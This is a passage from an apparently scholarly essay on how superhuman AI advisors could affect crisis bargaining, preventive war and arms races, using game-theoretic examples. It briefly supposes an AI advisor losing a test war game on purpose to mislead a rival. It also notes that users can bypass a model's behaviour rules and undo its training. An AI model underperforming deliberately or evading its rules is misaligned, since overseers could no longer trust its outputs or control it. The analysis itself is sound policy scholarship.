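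A common prior does not guarantee quick agreement either. Fey and Ramsay imagine two states, A and B, and six equally likely situations, of which A wins only in situations 1 and 2. A's evidence leaves situations 2, 5 and 6 possible, and B's leaves 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that situation 3 is false. A's estimate stays at 1/3, but B's estimate of A's chance rises to 1/2. A war elsewhere that shows how a new weapon performs could make two excellent advisors' estimates diverge in the same way.

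### Advisors with the same teachers

Rival advisors would meet few of the theorem's conditions. They would work from separate secret files, and their governments would have reasons to deceive each other. Each advisor might also doubt that the other was as good as itself. Aumann recognised a similar problem among people, who may respect each other's intelligence but still suspect each other of systematic bias. A rival's strength may also become harder to estimate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can show a rival's weapons and roughly how much computing power it has, but not which algorithms it runs. The post adds that a few well-placed spies could still learn a good deal.

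The advisors might come closer to a common prior. An AI system's starting beliefs come largely from its training, and two rivals' developers may use much of the same public text. One developer may also train its system on the other system's outputs. Given the same public evidence, such advisors would probably produce similar estimates, and any remaining gap would come mostly from their secret files. An advisor could also reason that it would share its rival's outlook if the rival's engineers had trained it, and so trust its own a little less.

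But advisors with similar training are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two advisors answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they give the same answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time. If instead most of their errors come from a shared flaw that misleads both of them on 8% of questions, an answer they agree on is right only about 92% of the time, which is little better than one advisor's answer alone.

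Some shared mistakes would not endanger peace. If both advisors put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, and war costs each side 10, both governments will accept any division that gives A between 70 and 90. B gives up more land than it had to, but the two states avoid war.

A shared mistake about the advantage of attacking first is far more dangerous. Suppose the side that attacks first would win 55% of the time, but both advisors estimate 70%. Each government then thinks an attack is worth 60 to it, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. With the correct figure, an attack is worth 45 to each, and an even split would satisfy both. The advisors in this example agree about everything, so comparing their estimates would not expose the error.

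Governments could look for such errors by consulting systems with different training, or human specialists who distrust the usual sources. But advisors who differ more will also disagree more often about who would win.

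## Not knowing how good the rival's advisor is

Two governments that agree on the strength of each other's armies can still disagree on how good each other's advisors are. Even if the two advisors are equally good, either government may doubt it. Each has seen its own advisor notice things that its officials missed, but it can judge the rival's advisor only from outside the rival's government.

Suppose A and B dispute land worth 100. Each would win a war half the time and lose 10 by fighting. If both know this, each will settle for anything above 40, so any division that gives A between 40 and 60 would suit both. Now suppose each thinks it has the better advisor and that this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. War now looks worth 65 − 10 = 55 to each, so each insists on at least 55, and no division of the land can give both that much.

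This is mutual optimism, but neither side has to be wrong about tanks or terrain. In general, let A's true chance of winning be *p*, and let A and B overestimate their own chances by *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub>. A demands at least *p* + *e*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will leave it at most *p* − *e*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No deal exists when

*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>,

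that is, when the combined overestimate exceeds the combined costs of war. The true odds drop out, so it makes no difference which side is stronger.

| A's overestimate | B's overestimate | Least A will accept | Most B will leave A | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 45 | 55 | Yes |
| 15 | 0 | 55 | 60 | Yes |
| 25 | 0 | 65 | 60 | No |
| 15 | 15 | 55 | 45 | No |

Small errors matter most when the expected losses from fighting are small. If a naval clash over a reef would cause each side losses of only 3 points, overestimates of 4 points each are enough to rule out a deal.

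Even if two governments agree about whose AI is better, both can expect an advantage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, but nobody knows how much that lead would matter in a war. In an essay for Perry World House, Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to follow because they expect to use the technology better than the Americans. Washington could then be confident because it has the better model, while Beijing expects to make up for a slightly worse model by using it more effectively.

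### Why advisors are hard to compare

Rendall and colleagues point out that satellites can count missile silos but can't count AI in the same way. Existing assessments of what AI systems can do are also imprecise and often wrong. Miles Brundage, writing in the same Perry World House volume as Mueller, notes that outsiders who can estimate a country's computing power may still not know what it is used for or who controls it, since one country can run a data centre in another.

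Even with a stolen copy of the rival's advisor, a state would not know how good the advisor is. Models can now reason for longer before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues explain that, with enough computing power, models can do many tasks that they fail when they answer quickly. A spy agency that tested the copy on a few machines would not learn how well the advisor could plan a campaign when running on a country's data centres. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how fast it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. These measurements would be useful, but they would not show how good the advisor is at strategy.

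Public benchmarks don't show how good a rival's advisor is either. AI has improved fastest on problems with clearly right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics, and a confrontation between nuclear powers poses few such problems. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that leaders won't have enough data on how a decision-support system performs in a crisis to know how far to trust it. They were writing about a government's own system, and a government has even less data on a rival's.

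Outsiders may also never have seen the best system. According to Brundage, companies around 2023 sometimes held back finished models for many months, and a government could keep one secret for longer. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see.

States may also mislead each other about their advisors, as they do about their armies. A state with a bad advisor may exaggerate its quality to get better terms, and a state with a good one may hide it, as B hid its mines. Mueller observes that AI companies attract investment by exaggerating what their technology will do, and that they have much more influence over public expectations than the American government has. Their claims may frighten a rival, but may also persuade the government at home that its advisor is worth those 15 points.

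### Traps for a rival that looks fewer moves ahead

A government that underrates its rival's advisor may also be tempted to set traps, luring the rival into moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. A side cannot avoid such moves if its planning horizon is too short. Pruet and colleagues define a system's planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge consequences, given realistic limits on time and computing power and the noise in its information.

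For example, A might leave a port lightly guarded. B can take it and supply an army through it, but at the eighth move A cuts the port off and strands the army. B's advisor would recommend taking the port if it could look only seven moves ahead, but not if it could look eight. Because a slightly longer horizon can reverse the advice, Pruet and colleagues expect a state's military options to change in jumps as its computing power grows.

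Suppose A gains 30 if B falls for this trap and loses 10 if B stays away. The trap is then worth setting whenever A thinks the chance that B will fall for it is above 25%. Pruet and colleagues add that AI makes such traps cheaper to set, and that a state may set them without intending to escalate.

If the two advisors are equally good, B's will probably see the trap. A loses 10, and B learns that A tried to strand B's army. B may then distrust generous offers too. If A later proposes to withdraw from a disputed valley, B's advisor cannot rule out a catch beyond its horizon, so B may turn down a real concession.

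Pruet and colleagues argue this but do not test it. In a real war, bad weather, breakdowns and disobedient officers make it hard for anyone to predict many moves ahead. If neither advisor can predict beyond the fifth move, A has little reason to set a trap that closes at the eighth.

### The CSIS games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, has tested how officials behave when they don't know how a rival uses AI. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience.

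The players made decisions for Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly split them between two rooms and gave both the same briefing, except that it gave one room an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the other that those capabilities were unknown. Purple's moves followed a script, although the players didn't know this. In the first round there was a crisis. In the second, Purple hit two of the ally's bases with missiles and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green itself, including its satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

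The two rooms did not differ significantly on most measures. Both combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the first round, the players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response ten times, compared with four times in the other room. The players who didn't know preferred mid-level moves that would test Purple, which made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the other room. In the last round they also chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using a stronger blow to make up for what they did not know.

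In the 55-against-45 example, both sides are sure they have the better advisor. The CSIS players had no such confidence, and uncertainty alone seems to have made them probe and then hit harder, but also want to talk. Players in the room that didn't know about Purple's AI made more diplomatic approaches and thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI.

This evidence is thin. CSIS reported six main comparisons between the rooms, and only the last-round response differed significantly. Even if there were no real differences, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. And because Purple followed a script, the games cannot show whether the harder response would have widened the war or ended it. CSIS called for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for comparisons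 with rivals that have more AI or none.

### Trusting a new technology too much, then too little

Horowitz gives a reason to expect these misjudgements to change over time. In his conceptual model, people often overestimate a new technology at first, so they rely on it too heavily and miss its errors. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it less than it deserves, even while it improves. Early in the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With more experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do. Horowitz notes that some technologies skip the early hype and that accidents can set adoption back.

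He is mostly concerned with how far states trust their own systems, but in a dispute between two states, the danger depends on how much better each thinks its own advisor is than its rival's. If A believes that an AI advisor adds 20 points to any state's chances, and knows that B has one too, the two effects cancel and A again expects even odds. The danger arises when A rates its own advisor highly and dismisses B's. If both governments underrate their own advisors but take the other's seriously, their shared pessimism will make a deal easier.

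A government uses its own advisor every day but cannot use its rival's, so experience may correct its estimate of how good its own advisor is but not its estimate of the rival's. If developers replace their systems every few months, even that experience will soon be out of date.

### Whether to hurry through the uncertain period

Sarah Kreps's essay for Perry World House argues that the period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because rivals cannot tell what each other's AI can do and so assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore wants developers to move quickly, but openly enough that other governments can follow their progress through published evaluations and signs of how much computing power is being used.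 Once AGI arrives, rival governments could use it to run separate simulations under shared rules, and so come closer to agreeing on what a blockade, for example, would lead to.

Kreps's proposal needs both speed and openness, but competition makes it hard to have both. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger. He reports that outside testing of new models now takes between a few days and a few weeks, and that the safety policies of three leading companies allow each to relax its safeguards if others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a race would leave less time to calm crises or negotiate agreements. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make states more afraid of being overtaken and less certain about the balance of power, which is the problem Kreps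 wants to solve.

Kreps's historical comparison also counts against rushing to AGI. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the crises over Korea and Cuba came after both it and the United States had the weapon. Two governments could likewise both have superhuman advisors and still not know whose was better. Kreps is persuasive about the danger of uncertainty, but reaching AGI sooner would not necessarily end that uncertainty. The wait may be short in any case. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect it within ten.

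### Demonstrations, shared tests and hotlines

A and B can avoid war without learning exactly how good each other's advisors are. In the example, their overestimates add up to 30 points, and a deal becomes possible once the total falls below 20. If each lowered its overestimate from 15 to 9, A would accept 49 and B would leave A as much as 51.

The most direct way to find out how good the rival's advisor is would be to have the two advisors play an unfamiliar war game against each other with equal computing power. An advisor can play below its ability but not above it, so each government would learn that its rival's advisor is at least as good as it looked, which is what an overconfident government needs to learn. But the game would also reveal how each advisor plans, and the other side could train its own advisor to exploit any habits it found. A state that expected to fight might also lose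 on purpose to make its rival more overconfident.

Shared tests would reveal less. A neutral body could ask both advisors to forecast the same events and publish only their scores. But skill at forecasting elections does not prove skill at planning a war, and either side could enter a different system from the one it actually uses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verification as an open problem that requires technical advances before countries can prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. Inspectors could look inside the systems, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, warn that inspectors might see algorithms, training data and patterns of use that reveal military weaknesses. Horowitz adds that disclosure could help a rival make its own AI more reliable.

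CSIS suggests that officials from rival states could instead use discussions and joint exercises to explore how automation might affect a crisis. They could do this without showing each other any code, although each side would still reveal something about how it expects to fight. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that even talks about safety give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and may say less in the talks as a result.

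A hotline reveals very little. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's malfunction for an attack, though Brundage warns that hotlines may be too slow if automated systems escalate faster than people can follow. The channel would do little to correct the 15-point error, because B could boast over a hotline too.

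A government can also, without giving anything away, have its own advisor plan the rival's side of the war, on the assumption that the rival has an exact copy. If A and B both did this, their overestimates would disappear, and they would again see a range of deals from 40 to 60. But a state whose advisor really is better would ask for less than it could get, and leaders who have paid a lot for that advisor may not accept the assumption.

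## Foreseen shifts in power and preventive war

Even if A and B cleared up every doubt about each other's armies, resolve and advisors, they would still face commitment problems, Fearon's second obstacle to a deal. These are most dangerous when both sides foresee that one will soon be much stronger, so they bear on the fifth premise of the hopeful argument, that foresight creates no new motive to fight.

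### Why a fully informed state might attack

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. A two-period example shows how.

States A and B divide 100 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes all 200 and each side loses 20. A would win that war with probability 0.7, so fighting then is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to A and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to B. B proposes the terms in each period, and in the second it will offer A only what A could then get by fighting.

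If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.6, a war in the second period would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A, so B will have to give A that much then. B can also give A up to 100 now. Waiting can be worth up to 140 to A, more than the 120 it expects from war, so a deal exists. For instance, A might get 80 now and 40 later, which leaves 80 for B.

If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2, a war in the second period would be worth nothing to A, so B will give A nothing then. Even if B hands over the whole 100 now, A gets at most 100 by waiting, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so A attacks.

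Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave A 100 now and 25 later, leaving A with 125 in total and B with 75. A turns it down because it knows that B would later keep the 25, so the deal fails even though neither side has made a mistake. In this example, A attacks whenever its chance of winning will fall below 0.4.

The result depends partly on who proposes the terms. If A could still propose them in the second period, it could demand 40 even with a 0.2 chance of winning, because fighting would leave B only 60. A would therefore wait. But Powell's general condition assumes the declining state gets the best terms its rival could credibly promise, and war still follows if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states facing one permanent shift, the threshold is a fall of 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning if war would destroy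 a tenth of what is at stake, and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth.

If war would destroy at least half of everything, no shift in power is large enough to make preventive war worthwhile. This is the crystal ball argument again, and it is reassuring about deliberate nuclear war but less so about conflicts that leaders expect to do little damage.

Long wars are some evidence that well-informed enemies keep fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon observed, in work that Powell cites, that by then both sides usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve. Private information may therefore explain why such a war starts, but it is a poor explanation of why the war continues for so long. This evidence applies less directly to wars between states, which are usually much shorter. Those fought between 1816 and 1985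 lasted about fifteen months on average.

### When seeing the future starts the war

In the example, A knew exactly how far its chance of winning would fall. Suppose instead that the fall to 0.2 is only 20% likely, and that A's chance otherwise stays at 0.7. By fighting in the second period, A could get 50 if its chance had stayed at 0.7 and nothing if it had fallen to 0.2. That averages 0.8 × 50 = 40, so waiting is worth up to 140, and A will wait if it can only guess whether its chance will fall.

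Then A gets an advisor that can foresee the collapse. In 80 of 100 such disputes, the advisor reports that nothing will change, and A waits. In the other 20, it reports a coming collapse, and A attacks. The number of wars rises from none to 20, although every forecast is right. A would still want the advisor, because it raises A's maximum expected payoff from 140 to 144.

Foresight has the opposite effect when a collapse is likely. Without foresight, A attacks if it puts the chance of a collapse above 60%, so it sometimes starts a war over a collapse that would not have happened.

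| Chance of a collapse | Wars in 100 disputes if A can only guess | Wars in 100 disputes if A foresees |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 |

Sudden collapses of power are unusual, so the upper rows probably describe more disputes than the lower ones. *Peaceful Uncertainty* supports this with a fuller model, in which states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in that model, but fewer than in earlier models, which assumed that states know about future shifts in advance. Tests on actual power shifts and wars between states supported the result. A superhuman advisor would make real governments more like the well-informed states in the earlier models.

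*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. The paper estimated these expectations with a statistical model of states' future power. Leaders may have expected something different, but a government with a good advisor would have a forecast of this kind. Even so, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* notes that large shifts in power are common and do not always lead to war.

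Rising states can also take advantage of their rivals' uncertainty. A state that expects new weapons next year may drag out negotiations until they arrive, blaming the delay on an election or a minister's illness. A rival that cannot tell whether the delay is deliberate may tolerate it for a while. If the rival's advisor could tell, a state with a real excuse would be safer, but a state that was stalling would be exposed to attack.

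Better knowledge can bring war closer even without a shift in power. Jervis thought Britain would have fought Hitler sooner if it had understood him, and Powell shows British policy moving toward war as evidence of his aims came in. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, did not want to rush to conclusions about Hitler's plans further east. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

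### If the rising state can stop

The 20% example assumes that B's rise is not something any state chooses. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from decisions to invest in arms, which a state can decide not to do. They show that if a rival can see the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has armed. On this account, preventive wars come from too little information about arming, and better intelligence should make them rarer.

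The running example shows why. Suppose A's chance of winning falls to 0.2 only if B arms. If B doesn't arm, it can satisfy A with 70 now and 50 later and keep 80. If B arms openly, A attacks and B gets 40, so B doesn't arm.

If B can arm in secret, it gives A 70 now, as if it were not arming, and takes the whole 100 in the second period, for a total of 130 over the two periods. A's advisor can deter B without catching it every time. Ignoring the cost of the weapons, B does better not to arm if the chance of discovery is above 56%, provided the discovery comes early enough for A to attack. B's own advisor will look for ways to lower the chance of discovery.

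The two results conflict less than they seem to, because which one applies depends mainly on whether the rising state can halt its rise. If an advisor exposes B's secret missile programme, B can cancel it and has a reason to. But B cannot easily promise that its population will stop growing or its factories will stop improving, so a forecast of twenty years of faster growth in B gives A a reason to attack, and B may have no good way to respond.

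B must also be able to prove that it has stopped. In the example, B could let A's chance of winning fall to 0.4 without provoking an attack, but only if A believed it would fall no further. B must also want to stop. Here it gains nothing from an open rise, because A's threat to fight limits B to 80 either way. If the same investment also cured diseases and doubled B's income, B might continue and risk an attack.

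If Debs and Monteiro are right that most large shifts in power come from arming, advisors should avert more preventive wars than they cause, at least where arming is hard to hide. Their argument applies less well to fears about economic and industrial growth, like Germany's fear of Russia in 1914.

Their peace also depends on always being ready to attack, which costs money. Powell shows that a state may fight because deterring a rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ready indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to ask whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. He apparently believed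 that deterrence would work but worried about its cost. He didn't start that war, and an advisor that showed him how long the United States could afford deterrence might have reassured him.

### First strikes and mountain passes

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from growing stronger over the coming years, and a pre-emptive war because it thinks an attack is imminent. Powell traces both to the same mechanism, a shift in power. In the pre-emptive case, the shift occurs because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

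In the earlier example, two advisors overrated the advantage of attacking first, and correcting their estimate made a deal possible again. An advisor that can tell a rival's exercise from its mobilisation should also prevent pre-emptive wars that begin with a false alarm. But if the advantage of striking first really is as large as the first two advisors estimated, good advisors on both sides will report it.

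Land can shift power too, as the Golan Heights did before the war of 1967. Fearon showed that a state can give up territory piece by piece without a war, as long as each piece changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single piece, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds suddenly. In Powell's version of the model, the change must be at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. Most hills would shift the odds by less than that, and an advisor could calm a dispute by showing that this is true of the hill in question.

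### When AI itself shifts the balance

Rivals may also fear each other's progress in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could leave other states at the mercy of whoever controlled it. They expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, the prospect of sabotage would deter states from making the attempt.

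Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling the training of a new model. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think a state could not easily protect itself. Putting a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

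People have proposed preventive attacks on new technologies before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

The proposal resembles Debs and Monteiro's result, with sabotage in place of war. Both require that each side can see what the other is building and that the state that is ahead can stop. Superhuman advisors could help with the first requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code inside a data centre and report only whether the centre was being used to build a dangerous new model. Human inspectors would also learn other secrets, which they could reveal when they returned home.

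Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat of preventive attack is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state might also race ahead to superintelligence and then use it to block the attack. He expects each side to watch the other almost to the point of paranoia.

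An advisor might improve the intelligence, but it could not reduce the number of targets or decide for two governments how much progress is too much. Sabotage is a further danger because it destroys little. Under Powell's condition, the less a conflict destroys, the smaller the shift in power that is worth fighting over. Leaders who would not bomb a data centre to prevent a five-point decline might well approve a computer virus, and the other side would then have to decide how to respond.

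Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep its own AI competitive, and make its society and data centres hard to cripple. An attacker would then gain little and still face retaliation. He thinks this can work because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither country would gain complete dominance at any single moment.

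Gradual shifts in power make preventive war less likely, but they may not prevent it if they all favor the same side. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide in each of ten periods, A would lose 20 by fighting, and A's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.05 per period. War now is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 20 = 680 to A. If B gives A everything in the first period and A fights in the second, A gets 100 + 0.65 × 900 − 20 = 665, so A attacks at once. If war would instead destroy a fifth of everything at stake, attacking at once is worth 560 and waiting a period is worth 568, so A waits. Mazarr's advice to stay even in AI is therefore as important as his forecast of gradual change, since a decline that soon reverses is much less of a reason to fight.

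Weisiger (2025) questions how much AI would shift power, arguing in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would rarely win a decisive victory over a capable opponent. Armies avoid being predictable, so even the best plan sometimes fails. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception, and the Allies could have cut off and encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger writes that an AI system might have found the same plan, but that it would still have been a gamble.

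He makes the same point about speed. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and factories can replace losses only at a limited rate. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and a single one that gets through may do intolerable damage. The victor must still govern the defeated country, which the United States could not do in Afghanistan and Iraq.

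If Weisiger is right, a rival's lead in AI looks more like a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 than a fall to 0.2, and A should wait. He adds that military AI would be politically destabilising only if leaders believed exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. A superhuman advisor could do the most good by correcting such beliefs. A government that wrongly expects to fall to 0.2 will attack, and an advisor that corrects the figure to 0.6 prevents the war. Informed people's estimates can differ widely. The blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence at more than 50%, while a reader who had also looked into the question puts it below 10%.

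But Weisiger reasons from past wars, and he acknowledges that AI might be much better than people at finding weaknesses in computer networks. An honest advisor could conclude that he is wrong about a particular weapon, which would give its government a reason to attack.

### Whether AI could make promises binding

Wars of this kind would disappear if B could make binding commitments. In the two-period example, B only has to guarantee A 25 in the second period. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose treaty bots as one way to make such commitments binding. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines in more detail how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival.

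A rising state cannot prove that it will be restrained just by spending money. An aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the money too and attack later. Public promises are also weak signals, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking his word to an enemy, and a state that dominates the world has less to fear from foreign disapproval.

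A deposit is more promising. If B leaves something worth more than 25 with a third party and would lose it by failing to pay, B will pay. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a state could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that its host could seize or destroy them. But a state that has just become far stronger might take the chips back by force, or might have grown so rich that it no longer cared about them.

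Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to know that such weapons made up most of the arsenal, that no one had secretly built weapons without this limit, and that the owner could not set them off by faking an attack. A missile that disables itself over a particular country would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

AI systems could refuse to help with an attack. Developers already write documents that set out how a model should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. But users can often bypass such rules, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training behind them. A system that refuses might still help design a successor that would assist with an attack.

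*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. But it would show only their current intentions, and leaders can change their minds or lose office. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a rival may expect a government to become more aggressive as it gets closer to dominance.

Most of these devices are more than advisors, because they take decisions out of people's hands. Advisors in the strict sense could still draft the terms and check whether each side was complying. They would probably help most with narrow promises, where both sides can verify compliance and the weaker side can still punish a violation. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, if a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep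 them lifted. Such a rule works against a state that still needs to trade with the rest of the world. A state that expects to dominate everyone has much less to lose. AI offers the least help in that case, even though a binding promise would be most valuable there.

*Demonstrating Restraint* finds reassurance more promising when the rival has doubts. Suppose A will attack if it sees more than a 60% chance that its position will collapse. A collapse requires that a decisive AI weapon is possible, that B is on course to build it, and that B would use it. If A puts each of these at 90%, the chance of a collapse is 73%, and A attacks. B's reassurances might persuade A that the chance of B using the weapon is only 70%. The chance of a collapse then falls to 57%, and A waits.

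An advisor could undo that by establishing that the weapon was possible and that B would certainly build it. The same reassurances would then leave A facing a 70% chance of a collapse, and A would attack. If the advisor instead established that no such weapon was possible, A would have nothing to fear, and B would not need to reassure it.

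## Arms competition when each side can foresee the other

A state that expects a rival to grow stronger can build more weapons instead of attacking. If the rival does the same, both may end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted a war. Better foresight could slow or speed up this competition, depending on what drives it.

### The security dilemma

In the security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but such a fleet could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring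 Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy against Britain, but he thinks the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

The dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack. Suppose B can offset every 100 that A spends on its army by spending 50. If A needs 25 to offset B's 50, the race soon ends. But if attack has the advantage and each side needs 120 to offset 100, successive responses to the first 100 grow to 120, 144 and 173. An attack advantage also gives each side more reason to strike first in a crisis.

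It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, while heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are especially useful to an attacker. Where the difference is clear, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and a state planning an attack reveals its intentions through the weapons it buys. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could make this distinction, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". In 1973 Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive, protected its troops.

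Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races and first strikes are likely, and peaceful states behave like aggressors | States alarm each other, but can usually all be fairly safe |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can show what they are and get warning of an attack | States are safest |

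An advisor could judge more precisely than any general staff which of a rival's units could cross a border and how far they could get. But if attack has the advantage, an accurate report of that is alarming. Jervis thinks the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood the danger, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

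### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

In the spiral model, state A arms out of fear, state B takes A's weapons as a sign of hostility and arms too, and A concludes that its fear was justified. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. In the deterrence model, war comes when a state looks weak and an aggressor takes advantage. Good Authority, a website on political science, gives Chamberlain's concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 as the classic example.

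The spiral model implies that a state should conciliate its rival, while the deterrence model implies that conciliation invites attack and that the state should stand firm. But under the spiral model, firmness escalates hostility. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that sometimes either approach works and sometimes neither does, but often one works while the other makes things worse. A government therefore needs to know which kind of rival it has.

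Governments can easily mistake a rival's fear for aggression. In 1949, a year before he misjudged China's fears in Korea, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. An advisor could have pointed out that a frightened Soviet Union would object to the treaty too, so its objections were poor evidence of whether it planned aggression.

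Good evidence is hard to find because, as Jervis (2001) observes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss.

Whether a state's weapons look defensive or offensive sometimes depends on how far back one traces its motive. The Soviet missiles in Cuba look defensive if Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. They look offensive if he wanted them to put pressure on West Berlin, as later research suggests. But he may have wanted that pressure to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which would make the missiles look defensive again. An advisor that read Khrushchev's mind perfectly might still have struggled to say whether he was an aggressor.

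Discovering that a rival is only afraid does not always help either. If two states each feel safe only with the larger army, they cannot both feel safe. Jervis calls such cases deep security dilemmas. He doubts that Stalin could have felt secure unless the United States had withdrawn entirely from Western Europe and much of the continent had deferred to Moscow.

### Two arms games

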